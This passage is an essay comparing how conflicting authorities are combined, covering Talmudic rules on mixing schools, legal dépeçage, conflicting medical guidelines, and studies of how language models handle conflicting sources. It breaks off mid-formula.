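Jewish law has a rule against mixing schools that is centuries older than the debate over talfiq. It concerns the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, two schools of rabbis who disagreed on many points of law in the first century. The rule comes from an old teaching preserved in the Talmud, the main collection of early rabbinic law and debate. In Sefaria's translation of *Eruvin*, the law always follows the House of Hillel, but anyone who wishes to follow the House of Shammai may do so. Under this rule, a person who adopts the leniencies of both is wicked, and one who adopts the stringencies of both is the fool in Ecclesiastes who "walks in darkness." Whichever House a person follows, they should accept both its leniencies and its stringencies.

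On one reading in the Talmud, the Houses are only an example, and the rule covers any two authorities who disagree as they did. Hadran's *Eruvin 7* gives this reading in full.

### Why strictness can be foolish

The rabbis condemned someone who collects leniencies, but they also faulted someone who always obeys the stricter view, even though that might seem pious. According to Rashi, the medieval commentator, as reported in *Eruvin 2* (Newman, 2013), the teaching is about a single dispute with two consequences, one strict and one lenient, so someone who is strict about both contradicts himself.

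The Talmud's example is a damaged spine. Under Jewish law, a dead body makes people and objects under the same roof ritually impure. So does a complete human spine, but not an incomplete one. The House of Shammai held that a spine is incomplete if it lacks two vertebrae, and the House of Hillel held that one is enough. According to the Babylonian rabbi Shmuel, the two houses disagreed in the same way about animals. An animal with an incomplete spine counts as fatally injured, so Jews may not eat it. The table shows what follows when exactly one vertebra is missing.

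| | Is the spine incomplete? | Does a human spine spread impurity under a roof? | May one eat an animal with such a spine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Shammai | No | Yes | Yes |
| House of Hillel | Yes | No | No |
| Strict on both | No for the human, yes for the animal | Yes | No |
| Lenient on both | Yes for the human, no for the animal | No | Yes |

Neither House is stricter overall, since each is strict on one question and lenient on the other. Their positions also reverse on the skull, where the House of Shammai counts a smaller hole as a deficiency than the House of Hillel does.

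The table also suggests why the person who is lenient on both questions is called wicked, while the person who is strict on both is called only a fool. Whichever House is right, the lenient person breaks the law on one of the questions. The strict person never breaks it, but has no consistent account of what an incomplete spine is.

### The alley in Neharde'a

The rabbis discussed this teaching because the people of Neharde'a, a town in Babylonia, seemed to have broken it. Jews may not carry things in public places on the Sabbath, but they may carry in an alley that is properly closed off. Neharde'a had an L-shaped alley. The rabbi Rav held that such an alley counts as open at both ends, while Shmuel disagreed. But for an alley that does count as open, Shmuel required a door, and Rav required only a doorway-shaped frame. The townspeople required a door because they followed Rav on the first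 question and Shmuel on the second.

Neither rabbi would have required a door for that alley. Rav thought a frame was enough, and Shmuel didn't think the alley was open. The requirement was therefore a composite verdict, yet Rav Sheizvi, a later rabbi, defended it. He said that the ban on combining stringencies applies only when they contradict each other. What counts as an open alley and what an open alley needs are separate questions, so a person can consistently give the strict answer to both. Both rabbis could also easily tolerate the practice, because a door met or exceeded what each of them required.

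Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak denied that the town had mixed the two views. By one account, Rav believed that a frame was enough but didn't want rabbis to tell the public so. In that case, the townspeople had followed Rav completely. By another account, Rav let rabbis teach the lenient rule, in which case only an answer like Rav Sheizvi's can justify the door.

Another rabbi objected to Rav Sheizvi's limit with a story about Rabbi Akiva, who picked a citron on the first day of the winter month of Shevat. The House of Shammai started the new year for trees on that day, and the House of Hillel started it on the fifteenth. The date mattered because in some years farmers set aside a tithe to eat in Jerusalem, and in others a tithe for the poor. Rabbi Akiva set aside both, though neither calendar required both for the same fruit. The Talmud's answer is that he had forgotten which date the House of Hillel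 taught and was covering both possibilities, not combining the two Houses' rulings. Double strictness can therefore be a sensible precaution for someone in doubt, even where it would be incoherent as a statement of the law.

Rav Sheizvi's test is narrower than the arguments against talfiq because it rules out only combinations of views that contradict each other. The worshipper who followed one school on touch and another on bleeding did not contradict himself, so he would pass the test, although Rav Sheizvi was speaking only about stringencies.

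### Dividing a lawsuit between states

Because accidents and contracts often involve several states, American courts can apply different states' laws to different issues in one lawsuit, even when nobody is looking for leniency. This is called *dépeçage*, from a French word for cutting up. After a plane crash, for example, a court might use Missouri law to decide whether the engine's maker is liable and California law to calculate what a Californian passenger's family should receive.

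The example comes from Stevenson's *Depecage* (2003), which traces how the practice developed. Courts once decided accident claims by the law of the place where the accident happened. In 1963, New York's highest court departed from this in *Babcock v. Jackson*. A driver from Rochester, New York, had crashed in Ontario and seriously injured his passenger, also from Rochester. An Ontario statute protected drivers from claims by their guest passengers. The court applied New York law to that issue, because New York had the greater interest in it, and let the passenger sue. In 1971 the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law, told courts to choose a state's law separately for each issue.

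Willis Reese, who led the drafting of that Restatement, defined dépeçage more narrowly in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1973. He reserved the term for cases in which applying different states' laws to different issues leads to a result that no single state's law could produce. *Babcock* doesn't qualify, because New York law alone would also have let the passenger sue. Reese's definition picks out the lawsuits whose results fail the condition of whole-answer endorsement.

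### An insurer liable under neither state's law

The standard example of dépeçage in this narrow sense is *Maryland Casualty Company v. Jacek*, decided by Judge Hartshorne (1957). Frank and Helen Jacek were a married couple from New Jersey. Frank bought car insurance there, then had an accident in New York that injured Helen, his passenger. The insurance company asked a federal court in New Jersey to rule on whether it would have to pay if Frank owed Helen damages.

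New Jersey did not allow spouses to sue each other. New York let them sue for negligence, but when its legislature gave them this right, it also provided that an insurance policy didn't cover injuries to the insured person's spouse unless it expressly said so. Frank's policy had no such clause. It promised to pay whatever he might "become legally obligated to pay."

The court had to follow New Jersey's rules for choosing between laws. Under those rules, the law of the place where the parties made the contract governed the policy, and the law of the place of the accident governed Helen's claim against Frank.

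| | Can Helen sue Frank? | Does the policy cover his liability to her? | Must the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's rules | Yes | No | No |
| New Jersey's rules | No | Yes | No |
| The court's combination | Yes (New York) | Yes (New Jersey) | Yes |

Hartshorne ruled against the company. He awarded Helen no damages, since the case was only about whether the policy covered them. But the company would have owed nothing if the couple, the policy and the accident had all been in the same state, whichever of the two it was.

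The result was less strange to the two states' courts than it looks in the table. New Jersey's highest court had already made an insurer pay in a similar case, *Clement v. Atlantic Casualty* (1953), in which the couple were engaged at the time of the accident and married the day after the woman sued. According to Hartshorne, New York's courts had consistently held that their state's insurance law applied to every New York policy but not to policies issued elsewhere. So they wouldn't have made a New York insurer pay, but they saw no reason to protect a New Jersey one. The combination doesn't match either state's rules for its own residents, but both states' courts would probably have tolerated it in a case that crossed the border.

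### A rule without its companion

The main objection to a mixed ruling is that it separates rules that belong together. New York gave spouses the right to sue each other in 1937 (New York State Law Revision Commission, 2014). Legislators passed the insurance exclusion with it because they feared that couples would collude to defraud insurers. They might not have accepted the right to sue without the exclusion, but the ruling in *Jacek* applied the right without it.

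New Jersey's half of the combination has a similar weakness. The state had no exclusion for spouses, but it had little need for one because it didn't let spouses sue each other. The lack of an exclusion is therefore poor evidence that the state intended insurers to cover spouses.

Defenders of dépeçage reply that courts should ask whether each state's law still serves its purpose in the case. Stevenson argues that dividing a case into issues shows courts where states' policies really conflict and respects each state's right to make its own laws. In *Babcock*, applying New York's rule about passengers helped a New Yorker recover from another New Yorker. If Ontario's rule existed to keep insurance cheap for Ontario's drivers, a claim under a New York insurance policy did not undermine that purpose.

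This defense justifies only one of the two choices of law in *Jacek*. New York had little reason to protect a company that had sold a policy in New Jersey. But New Jersey had an obvious interest in whether two of its residents could sue each other, and the court gave that interest no weight. A court that assigned each issue to the state most concerned with it would probably have applied New Jersey law to both and found that Helen couldn't sue. The court arrived at its combination by applying fixed rules based on where the contract was signed and where the accident happened, without comparing the states' interests.

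New Jersey later adopted the combination as its own law. According to *Purcell v. Kapelski*, a later federal decision, the state's courts ended the ban on suits between spouses over car accidents. They reasoned that a lawsuit was unlikely to disrupt a marriage when an insurer would be paying. They also dismissed the fear of collusion, because New Jersey had long let guest passengers sue their drivers without bad results, despite the same risk. After New York's exclusion had stood for 61 years, a court called it anachronistic and asked the legislature to reconsider it. The court said that millions of married New Yorkers didn't know their insurance failed to cover their spouses.

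These later events show that the combination was workable, but they don't fully justify the ruling. New Jersey's courts adopted the combination after considering whether spouses should be able to sue when insurance would pay. In 1957 nobody had to answer that question, because each half of the result came from a different state.

### What the Restatement (Third) provides

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, is writing a third Restatement on conflict of laws. Restatements aren't binding, but American courts often rely on them. According to the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws*, in 2022 members approved the part that deals with dépeçage, subject to editing. It represents the Institute's position until the official text comes out. The Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) reports that members approved chapters on other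 topics in May 2026.

Under the new text, courts can still choose a law separately for each issue, a practice called dépeçage, but they should not do so when the result would be contrary to the policies of all the relevant states. The American Law Institute says that no bright-line rule can mark the limit, but it describes two fairly clear cases of misuse. In one, a state has two rules so closely connected in purpose that applying only one would distort its law. In the other, one of a state's rules balances or softens another, and a court applies only one of them even though the result cannot plausibly be attributed to the policy of another relevant state.

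In one of its illustrations, an imaginary state X makes people pay for a certain kind of injury even if they weren't negligent, but limits the damages. State Y makes people pay only if they were negligent, and sets no limit. Amelia and Bernard both live in Y. While they are in X, Amelia injures Bernard without being negligent.

| | Is Amelia liable without negligence? | Is there a limit on damages? | What can Bernard recover? |
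|---|---|---|---|
| State X | Yes | Yes | A limited amount |
| State Y | No | No | Nothing |
| Combination | Yes (X) | No (Y) | An unlimited amount |

The usual rules would lead to the combination, because the place of the accident matters most for liability and the parties' home state matters most for limits on damages. The Institute rejects the combination because X adopted the limit to balance its stricter rule on liability. The combination gives Bernard more than either state would, so it isn't a compromise between them.

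The Institute suggests looking at how courts handle a partly unconstitutional statute to decide whether two rules can be separated. Courts strike out only the invalid part unless the rest would be badly distorted on its own, in which case they strike out the whole statute. This resembles the earlier test for linked issues.

In its illustrations, the Institute approves only combinations whose result one of the relevant states would reach alone. In a variation on the case above, Y recognizes a similar claim and has no limit on damages. A court may then take the claim from X and the absence of a limit from Y, because unlimited damages are Y's own policy. But the general rule is more permissive than these examples. It doesn't forbid a result that no state's law would produce, and such a result could still serve every state's policies to some degree.

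The abstract in *Symeonides on Issue by Issue Analysis and Depeçage* reports that most American courts choose laws issue by issue, but that this seldom leads them to apply different states' laws to the same claim. It adds that such combinations are usually harmless and that courts can avoid the harmful ones.

If a court decides that two issues must stay together, the Institute tells it to identify the primary issue and apply that issue's governing law to both. Issues about conduct normally take priority over issues about the parties. If state X creates a claim with limited damages and state Y has no similar claim, X's law therefore governs both issues, and the injured person recovers the limited amount.

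*Jacek* is a hard case under these rules. New York's exclusion balanced its permission to sue, and New Jersey had no policy of making insurers pay for suits between spouses, since it didn't allow them. Both points count against combining the two states' laws. But the Institute also tells courts to disregard a law that doesn't cover the facts of a case, and New York's courts had said the exclusion didn't cover policies issued in other states. If New York's legislators meant to protect only insurers who issued policies there, the ruling was consistent with their compromise. If they would have opposed suits between spouses whenever an insurer had to pay, the court should have used one state's law for both issues. The company would then have owed nothing, though under New York law Helen could still have sued Frank for his own money.

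## Conflicts between medical guidelines

A court that combines two states' laws has to announce the result and give its reasons. Doctors can combine clinical guidelines less openly, taking a diagnosis from one and a treatment goal from another, because guidelines are only advisory. Doctors have many guidelines to choose from, and these often conflict.

While preparing to update a German guideline, Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025) measured how much guidelines disagree about preventing heart attacks and strokes in people who don't yet have cardiovascular disease. For *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, they collected 26 guidelines from 15 organizations and extracted 581 recommendations. They grouped the recommendations that answered the same clinical question into 124 clusters and compared the advice and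 the evidence within each.

| Result | Clusters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, with a large body of strong evidence ("highly consistent") | 4 | 3% |
| Consistent, with less evidence or conflicting evidence | 40 | 32% |
| Low inconsistency | 57 | 46% |
| Moderate inconsistency | 12 | 10% |
| High inconsistency | 11 | 9% |

The guidelines agreed in 44 clusters, but only four of these counted as highly consistent, because that label also required strong evidence.

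Even the four recommendations depend on how the researchers drew the clusters. Three advise against routinely prescribing nicotinic acid, fibrates or aspirin for prevention alone. The fourth, which only two guidelines made, is 20 mg a day of the statin atorvastatin for people at high risk. Three guidelines strongly opposed aspirin, but three others recommended deciding according to the patient's age and risk. If the researchers had put all six in one cluster, the agreement on aspirin would have disappeared.

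Another 136 topics appeared in only one guideline, and half the guidelines contributed seven recommendations or fewer. A doctor who wants a complete prevention plan therefore usually has to draw on several guidelines, so the plan will often be a composite even if they never contradict one another.

### Why panels reach different answers

Guideline panels often start from much the same research. *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk between International Cardiovascular Disease Primary Prevention* (Chapman, Breslin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Australian, English and American prevention guidelines rely on similar evidence but make different recommendations.

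Guidelines conflict partly because panels interpret the same trial differently. SPRINT, a large American trial, compared systolic blood pressure targets of 120 and 140. Systolic pressure is the first number in a reading such as 140/90 and diastolic pressure is the second, both in millimeters of mercury. The trial's results helped persuade American cardiologists to lower their threshold for diagnosing hypertension, or high blood pressure, to 130/80 in 2017. Philip, Beaney and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines*, found 27 guidelines published after SPRINT. Fourteen discussed the trial, but only the American one lowered its diagnostic threshold because of it.

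In *Hypertension in adults* (2019), Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) explained why it was not persuaded by the trial. The trial measured blood pressure with automated devices after a period of rest, which NICE's committee expected to give lower readings than an ordinary British clinic would. Many participants already had heart or kidney disease, and many were on treatment before the trial began. The committee also worried that doctors in the trial had stopped some medicines once patients reached their targets.

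Panels can also agree on what a trial found and still value the results differently. The lower target in SPRINT reduced deaths and cardiovascular events, but it increased injuries from falls and acute kidney damage. The trial results alone can't determine whether the benefits are worth the harms, because that also requires a judgment about what matters to patients.

Health systems also differ in what they can afford. NICE has to consider the National Health Service's budget, so it modeled the cost of treating mild hypertension. For people aged 60, treatment was good value at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but the result was uncertain at around 5%. Poorer countries have tighter budgets. Philip and colleagues compared 48 guidelines from around the world and found that 63% of those from low-income countries started treatment with a diuretic, a cheap type of drug, while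 those from rich countries usually gave doctors a choice of drugs.

Some guidelines differ partly because their evidence was reviewed at different times. NICE last reviewed the evidence on blood pressure targets in 2019 and 2022, before the latest European and American guidelines came out. According to NICE's *Update information*, its February 2026 revision only added advice on healthy living.

Whether a compromise makes sense depends on why the guidelines disagree. Averaging can work when panels have made separate estimates of the same quantity, but if one panel had newer evidence, a doctor has little reason to average its answer with the older one. If the panels differ because one country can afford more treatment, the midpoint suits neither country's budget.

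### Three linked numbers for blood pressure

A blood pressure guideline sets three main numbers: the reading at which a patient has hypertension, the reading at which to start drugs, and the target for treatment. The table gives these numbers, based on clinic readings, for a 50-year-old with no other conditions and a low risk of cardiovascular disease. The American figures come from the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 guideline it wrote with the American College of Cardiology and other groups. The European figures come from a commentary for European Renal Best Practice by Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026), kidney specialists who compared the American guideline with recent European ones.

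| Body | Hypertension begins at | Drugs begin at | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 140/90 | 140/90 as an option; 160/100 as standard | Below 140/90 |
| American Heart Association and partners (2025) | 130/80 | 130/80 if lifestyle changes fail for 3 to 6 months; otherwise 140/90 | Below 130/80 |
| European Society of Cardiology (2024) | 140/90 | 140/90 | 120–129/70–79 |
| European Society of Hypertension (2023) | 140/90 | 140/90, after trying lifestyle changes for 3 months if below 150/95 | Below 130/80 |

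If each of the three systolic numbers can be 130 or 140, there are eight combinations, and the four bodies accept only three of them for this patient.

| Hypertension begins at | Drugs begin at | Target | Who accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | Below 130 | American Heart Association |
| 140 | 140 | Below 130 | Both European societies |
| 140 | 140 | Below 140 | NICE |
| 130 | 140 | Below 130 | None of the four |
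| 130 | 140 | Below 140 | None of the four |
| 140 | 130 | Below 130 | None of the four |
| 130 | 130 | Below 140 | None of the four |
| 140 | 130 | Below 140 | None of the four |

The last two combinations make no sense. Under them, a patient with a reading of 135 would start taking drugs to get below 140, even though she is already below it. A target can be lower than the reading at which drugs begin, as in both European guidelines, but it can't sensibly be higher. Panels treat the numbers as linked. Philip and colleagues found that 88% of guidelines used the same number for diagnosis and for the target. When NICE found no evidence on when to start drugs for mild hypertension in people over 80, it chose 150/90 to match its target for that age group.

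The diagnostic threshold is easier to change separately. Starting drugs at 130 while diagnosing hypertension at 140 means treating people who don't officially have the disease, but both European societies already recommend this for some patients at higher risk. The opposite mixture, diagnosing at 130 and starting drugs at 140, gives people between those thresholds a diagnosis without a prescription. This is workable because they can still exercise more and eat less salt, though the American panel would want drugs for those whose pressure stayed high.

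These numbers also depend on how blood pressure is measured. None of the four uses 135/85, the midpoint between the American and British thresholds, to diagnose hypertension from clinic readings. But NICE does use 135/85 as the threshold for average readings taken at home or by a portable monitor during the day, which it says correspond to clinic readings about 5 points higher. Someone checking whether an expert body uses 135/85 could easily miss that NICE applies it to a different kind of reading.

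Estimates of risk can cause the same mistake. The American guideline counts a ten-year risk of 7.5% as high only when it is calculated with PREVENT. Kanbay and colleagues equate this with 15% on the older Framingham score. A doctor who applied the 7.5% cutoff to a Framingham score would therefore classify many more people as high-risk than the American panel intended.

A value between two guidelines' targets can be a expert panel's own recommendation rather than a composite. The American guideline encourages doctors to bring systolic pressure below 120, while the European Society of Hypertension advises against aiming that low. The European Society of Cardiology recommends a range of 120 to 129, which meets the American guideline's minimum goal without going below the European Society of Hypertension's limit. According to *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management*, the European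 Society of Cardiology also allows more lenient targets for patients the range could harm, including those who are frail, are 85 or older, or get symptoms when their blood pressure drops on standing.

### Exercise and behavioral therapy for ME/CFS

A compromise is harder to find for myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). The illness causes lasting exhaustion, and symptoms typically get worse after exertion. Doctors have treated it with graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps, and with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

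NICE once supported both graded exercise therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for ME/CFS. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes how NICE reversed its position in its 2021 guideline, NG206. NICE now tells doctors not to offer graded exercise therapy and not to use CBT as a primary treatment. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) viewed CBT more favorably in its report N21-01, finding a short-term benefit, although both bodies had appraised data from the same study, the PACE trial.

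Neither NICE nor someone who trusts the trials would have good reason to support the obvious compromise on exercise, a gentler program with smaller steps. NICE objects to fixed increases, and the gentler program would still have them. The trials found a benefit from the full program, and a weaker form may not produce the same benefit.

Halving the number of CBT sessions would also produce a treatment that neither body endorses. CBT would still be the primary treatment, which NICE rejects, and IQWiG's finding concerns the therapy as researchers tested it. A better approach is to offer CBT as support alongside other care, which a doctor could do without contradicting either body. Chen's account of NICE's position allows this use, and IQWiG's finding doesn't require CBT to be the main treatment.

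The disagreement may also be about who has the illness. Chen counts six sets of diagnostic criteria still in use, published between 1991 and 2021. A treatment that helped patients diagnosed under one set might not help those diagnosed under another. Someone who takes a diagnosis from one source and a treatment from another could therefore apply trial results to patients unlike those in the trial.

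### A patient with several diseases

Guidelines can also produce a composite when they don't disagree about anything. Most cover a single disease, and many older patients have several.

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical practice guidelines and quality of care for older patients with multiple comorbid diseases*, imagined a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, hypertension and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They applied the guideline for each disease as if she had only that one, then combined the recommendations. She would have to take 12 drugs, costing $406 a month, and follow complicated rules on diet, exercise and monitoring. An expert panel had recommended each part of this regimen, but no panel had written or tested the combination.

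A single invented patient can't show how common the problem is, and researchers may choose her diseases to make a point. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, thought studies of this kind probably overstated the problem, so they examined 12 NICE guidelines instead. Starting from the guidelines for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, a family doctor and two pharmacists listed every drug recommended for long-term use. They then checked the *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference on medicines, for drugs that could harm a patient who also had one of the other 11 conditions, and for drugs that interact with others recommended for the same condition or for any of the other 11.

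| Starting guideline | Recommended drugs | Serious conflicts with another disease | Potentially serious interactions with another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 32 | 133 |
| Depression | 13 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 10 | 111 |

Chronic kidney disease accounted for 43 of the 48 conflicts with another disease. Interactions between drugs were much more common, but the guidelines rarely mentioned them. The diabetes guideline discussed only two, and the heart failure guideline discussed none.

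These figures count pairs of drugs, not patients harmed. "Potentially serious" describes how bad an interaction could be, not how likely it is. Some pairs are also rare. A statin recommended for diabetes can interact with ciclosporin, a second-choice drug for rheumatoid arthritis, but only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis. The painkiller tramadol and the usual type of antidepressant are a more common pair, since over 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so the exact counts no longer describe NICE's advice.

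Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, found the same pattern in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar and can protect the kidneys. Only 37 pairs of recommendations gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients, but 2,442 pairs conflicted only in patients who met the conditions of both recommendations. For example, one recommendation might favor the drug for kidney disease and another might warn against it for low blood pressure. The panels that wrote them needn't disagree about any patient with just one of these problems, and they might even agree about a patient with both if asked.

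In the terms used for the mammogram schedules, most of these regimens are unaddressed composites, because each panel considered only its own disease. Some are worse, because they include a treatment that the source guideline advises against for that patient. For example, NICE's diabetes guideline listed pioglitazone as an option but warned doctors not to give drugs of its type to patients with heart failure. A doctor who took pioglitazone from that guideline and overlooked the warning could give it to a patient with heart failure.

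### Tailored care and negotiated guidelines

Defenders of guidelines reply that they aren't meant to be combined this way. NICE says its recommendations aren't mandatory and don't override a professional's responsibility to suit care to the individual. It repeatedly tells doctors to use clinical judgment for people who are frail or have several conditions, and it has a separate guideline on multiple conditions. A doctor who assembles a regimen by following every recommendation literally therefore ignores the guidelines' own advice to use clinical judgment.

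Dumbreck and colleagues illustrate tailoring with a 72-year-old man newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. He also has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease, and already takes seven drugs. His heart failure rules out the diabetes drug pioglitazone. A sulfonylurea, another diabetes drug, could interact with the warfarin he takes to prevent blood clots. He can take metformin if his doctor monitors his kidneys closely.

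He chooses metformin. His doctor also stops amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that might be making his ankles swell and that interacts with his statin. His blood pressure is low enough to allow this, and the doctor will keep checking it. No guideline contains this plan, so it is as much a composite as the 79-year-old woman's regimen. But his doctor has considered how the parts of the plan affect each other, can explain each choice, and will change the plan if it goes wrong.

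But doctors need information to tailor care. A guideline that recommends 11 drugs and discusses none of their 111 potentially serious interactions leaves most of the tailoring to them. Clinical trials often don't help much either, because their participants tend to be younger, healthier and on fewer drugs than ordinary patients.

Guidelines are often compromises themselves. Thirteen organizations put their names to the 2025 American blood pressure guideline, and some of their experts may have preferred different numbers. The two European societies issued joint guidelines from 2003 to 2018, according to *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, then published separate ones in 2023 and 2024. If they negotiated a joint target again, it could fall between their current targets, and it would become a source position once they published it.

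A doctor or chatbot that splits the difference between guidelines might arrive at the same target as a guideline panel, and that target might work equally well. But the panel has to consider whether the target fits its thresholds, which patients need an exception, and what harm the treatment could do. NICE publishes the reasons for its recommendations, says where it had no evidence, and lists the questions that need more research. Readers can then challenge the reasoning, and the panel can correct it, as NICE did when it withdrew its support for graded exercise therapy. A doctor who departs from the guidelines for one patient can meet a similar standard by recording the reasons, explaining them to the patient, and checking the results. An unexamined blend gives the patient none of these safeguards, even when every number in it comes from a respected guideline.

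## Experiments that give language models conflicting sources

Someone who gets a blend of treatment guidelines from a language model may not know to ask why it departs from them, as a patient could ask a doctor about a treatment plan. Researchers have begun to test what models do when their sources conflict, and most of the experiments date from 2026.

A model given conflicting sources can follow one, blend several into a composite answer, or present each view separately. In each case, it can also tell the user that the sources disagree. Few experiments record all of this. If graders can only mark an answer as matching one source, matching the other, or wrong, they will mark a composite as wrong, and the results won't show that it was a composite.

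### Which guideline a model follows

In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) tested models on decisions about scans of the brain and nervous system. They wrote 30 fictional cases in which an American medical society's guideline conflicted with a French, British, Canadian or European one over whether to order a scan, which kind, when, or how to do it. The main models, all now old, were OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral AI, and DeepSeek R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers tested them in March and April 2025.

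When the prompt described the patient without mentioning a guideline, each model gave the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. When asked in French, Mistral Large still gave it in 24 cases, DeepSeek R1 in 25 and o3 in 26.

The researchers then told the models which guideline to use. The table shows how many answers out of 30 matched it.

| | OpenAI o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
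| American guideline, name only | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Other guideline, name only | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| American guideline, with web search | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Other guideline, with web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| American guideline, with full text | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Other guideline, with full text | 27 | 24 | 26 |

Supplying the guideline's full text worked best. In the detailed results, o3 scored 95% across both sets of guidelines, DeepSeek R1 exactly 90%, and Mistral Large 86.7%, although the paper's abstract gives accuracies above 90% for all the models. Some of the improvement may also come from a change of interface. The researchers ran the name-only tests through the companies' programming interfaces, but they ran the web searches and uploaded the guidelines on the public chat websites, where the models may behave differently.

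Even so, the size of the recovery suggests that the models failed mostly because they didn't know what the non-American guidelines recommended. Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the training data, since American sources dominate medical writing in English. They also suspect that many of the people who rate answers during training judge them by American standards.

Newer models still have trouble with non-American advice. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the US and International editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, and built 731 cases on which the editions differ. Web search improved the results of Google's Gemini models on the International guidance by 4.2 percentage points, but supplying the right edition helped much more. The International edition is also a blend,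 since it draws on American, British, European and other guidelines, but its publisher issues and updates it as a whole, which makes it a source position.

In *AI-Generated Diet and Exercise Recommendations for Cardiovascular Health*, most chatbot answers were closer to American than to European heart guidelines, but their advice on diet didn't lean substantially toward either. The language of a question can matter more than it did for brain scans. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that it affects which country's institutions a chatbot assumes the user means.

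Models also respond to cues about the sources themselves. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested them on conflicting written summaries, figures and forecasts from outside tools. The models followed newer evidence more consistently than evidence that the prompt described as reliable. Favoring newer evidence is useful when a society has replaced its own guideline, but it is a poor way to choose between two current guidelines, since the later one isn't always based on better evidence.

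### Answers that match neither guideline

Bazerbachi and colleagues also tested MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. When the prompt named no guideline, the model's answers matched the American recommendation in 19 of the 30 English cases, the other recommendation in none, and neither in 11. In French, 18 answers matched the American recommendation, two matched the other and ten matched neither.

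Some of those 11 answers could be composites that, for example, take the type of scan from one guideline and the timing from another. But the researchers put every incorrect suggestion in one category, even suggestions of scans that don't exist, such as the "PERRIA scintigraphy" DeepSeek R1 suggested to confirm brain death. The published results therefore can't show whether MedGemma combined guidelines or just made mistakes.

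Many of the 11 are probably plain mistakes. MedGemma had the highest error rate of the four models, and it has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with DeepSeek R1's 671 billion. It also did badly when the prompt named a guideline, matching the American one in 15 of 30 English cases and the other in one case.

The larger models' results have the same gap. These models failed in 19 to 21 of the 30 cases when the prompt named a non-American guideline and gave no further help. An answer that presented American advice as French would be a misattribution. One that mixed French and American advice would be a composite, and probably a misattribution too. The scores show only that the answer didn't match the guideline in the prompt.

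An answer can also include material that appears in none of the guidelines. In the study of heart advice, the American and European guidelines gave slow walking, cooking and light housework as examples of light exercise. The chatbots repeated these and added others, including golf and rowing. A grader looking for composites would have to distinguish such additions from parts that came from another source.

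### How often models blend

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, November 2026) gave a model two opposed roles with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them, and included a category for responses that blended the two. The eight pairs included a buyer and a seller, a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, and a follower of Kant's ethics and a utilitarian. Each pair came with 20 tasks, 10 designed to favor each role.

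The five models, all small or mid-sized, were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and the newer Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labeled 45% of the answers as coming from one role (which the researchers call dominance), 30% as blending the two into a compromise, 23% as answering from each role separately, and 2% as declining or asking which role to take. The models answered from one role more often than they blended the two, even though preference training can favor a hedge that nobody ranks first, as the Borda count result showed.

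Many of the compromises also leaned toward one side. The labeling model placed each answer on a five-point scale between the two roles, and 35% of the compromises were off the midpoint, so about a fifth of all answers were balanced blends. For the buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned toward the buyer. A second labeling model, GLM-5.2, classified almost the same proportion of answers as compromises but placed 54% of those compromises off the midpoint.

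The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Telling a model that it held two personas made it more likely to answer from each in turn, while merging their traits into one description made it more likely to take a side. These changes shifted the mix of responses about nine times as much as ordinary paraphrasing did. All the prompts asked for an answer from a single person, which probably discouraged models from presenting the views separately. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would blend two guidelines when answering an ordinary question.

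This design can detect intermediate verdicts but not patchworks, because it places each answer on a single scale. Suppose the buyer wants a low price and a generous return policy, and the seller wants a high price and no returns. An answer that combines the high price with the generous policy could score near the middle, and so could one that proposes a moderate price and a moderate policy.

### Estimates that no source gave

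It is easier to see whether an answer matches a source when the answer is a number. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace chat where four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of a company's customers who stay. The models, most of them from 2025, were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

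In one version, an analyst puts customer retention at 49%, while the other three sources say 80%, 82% and 85%. The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

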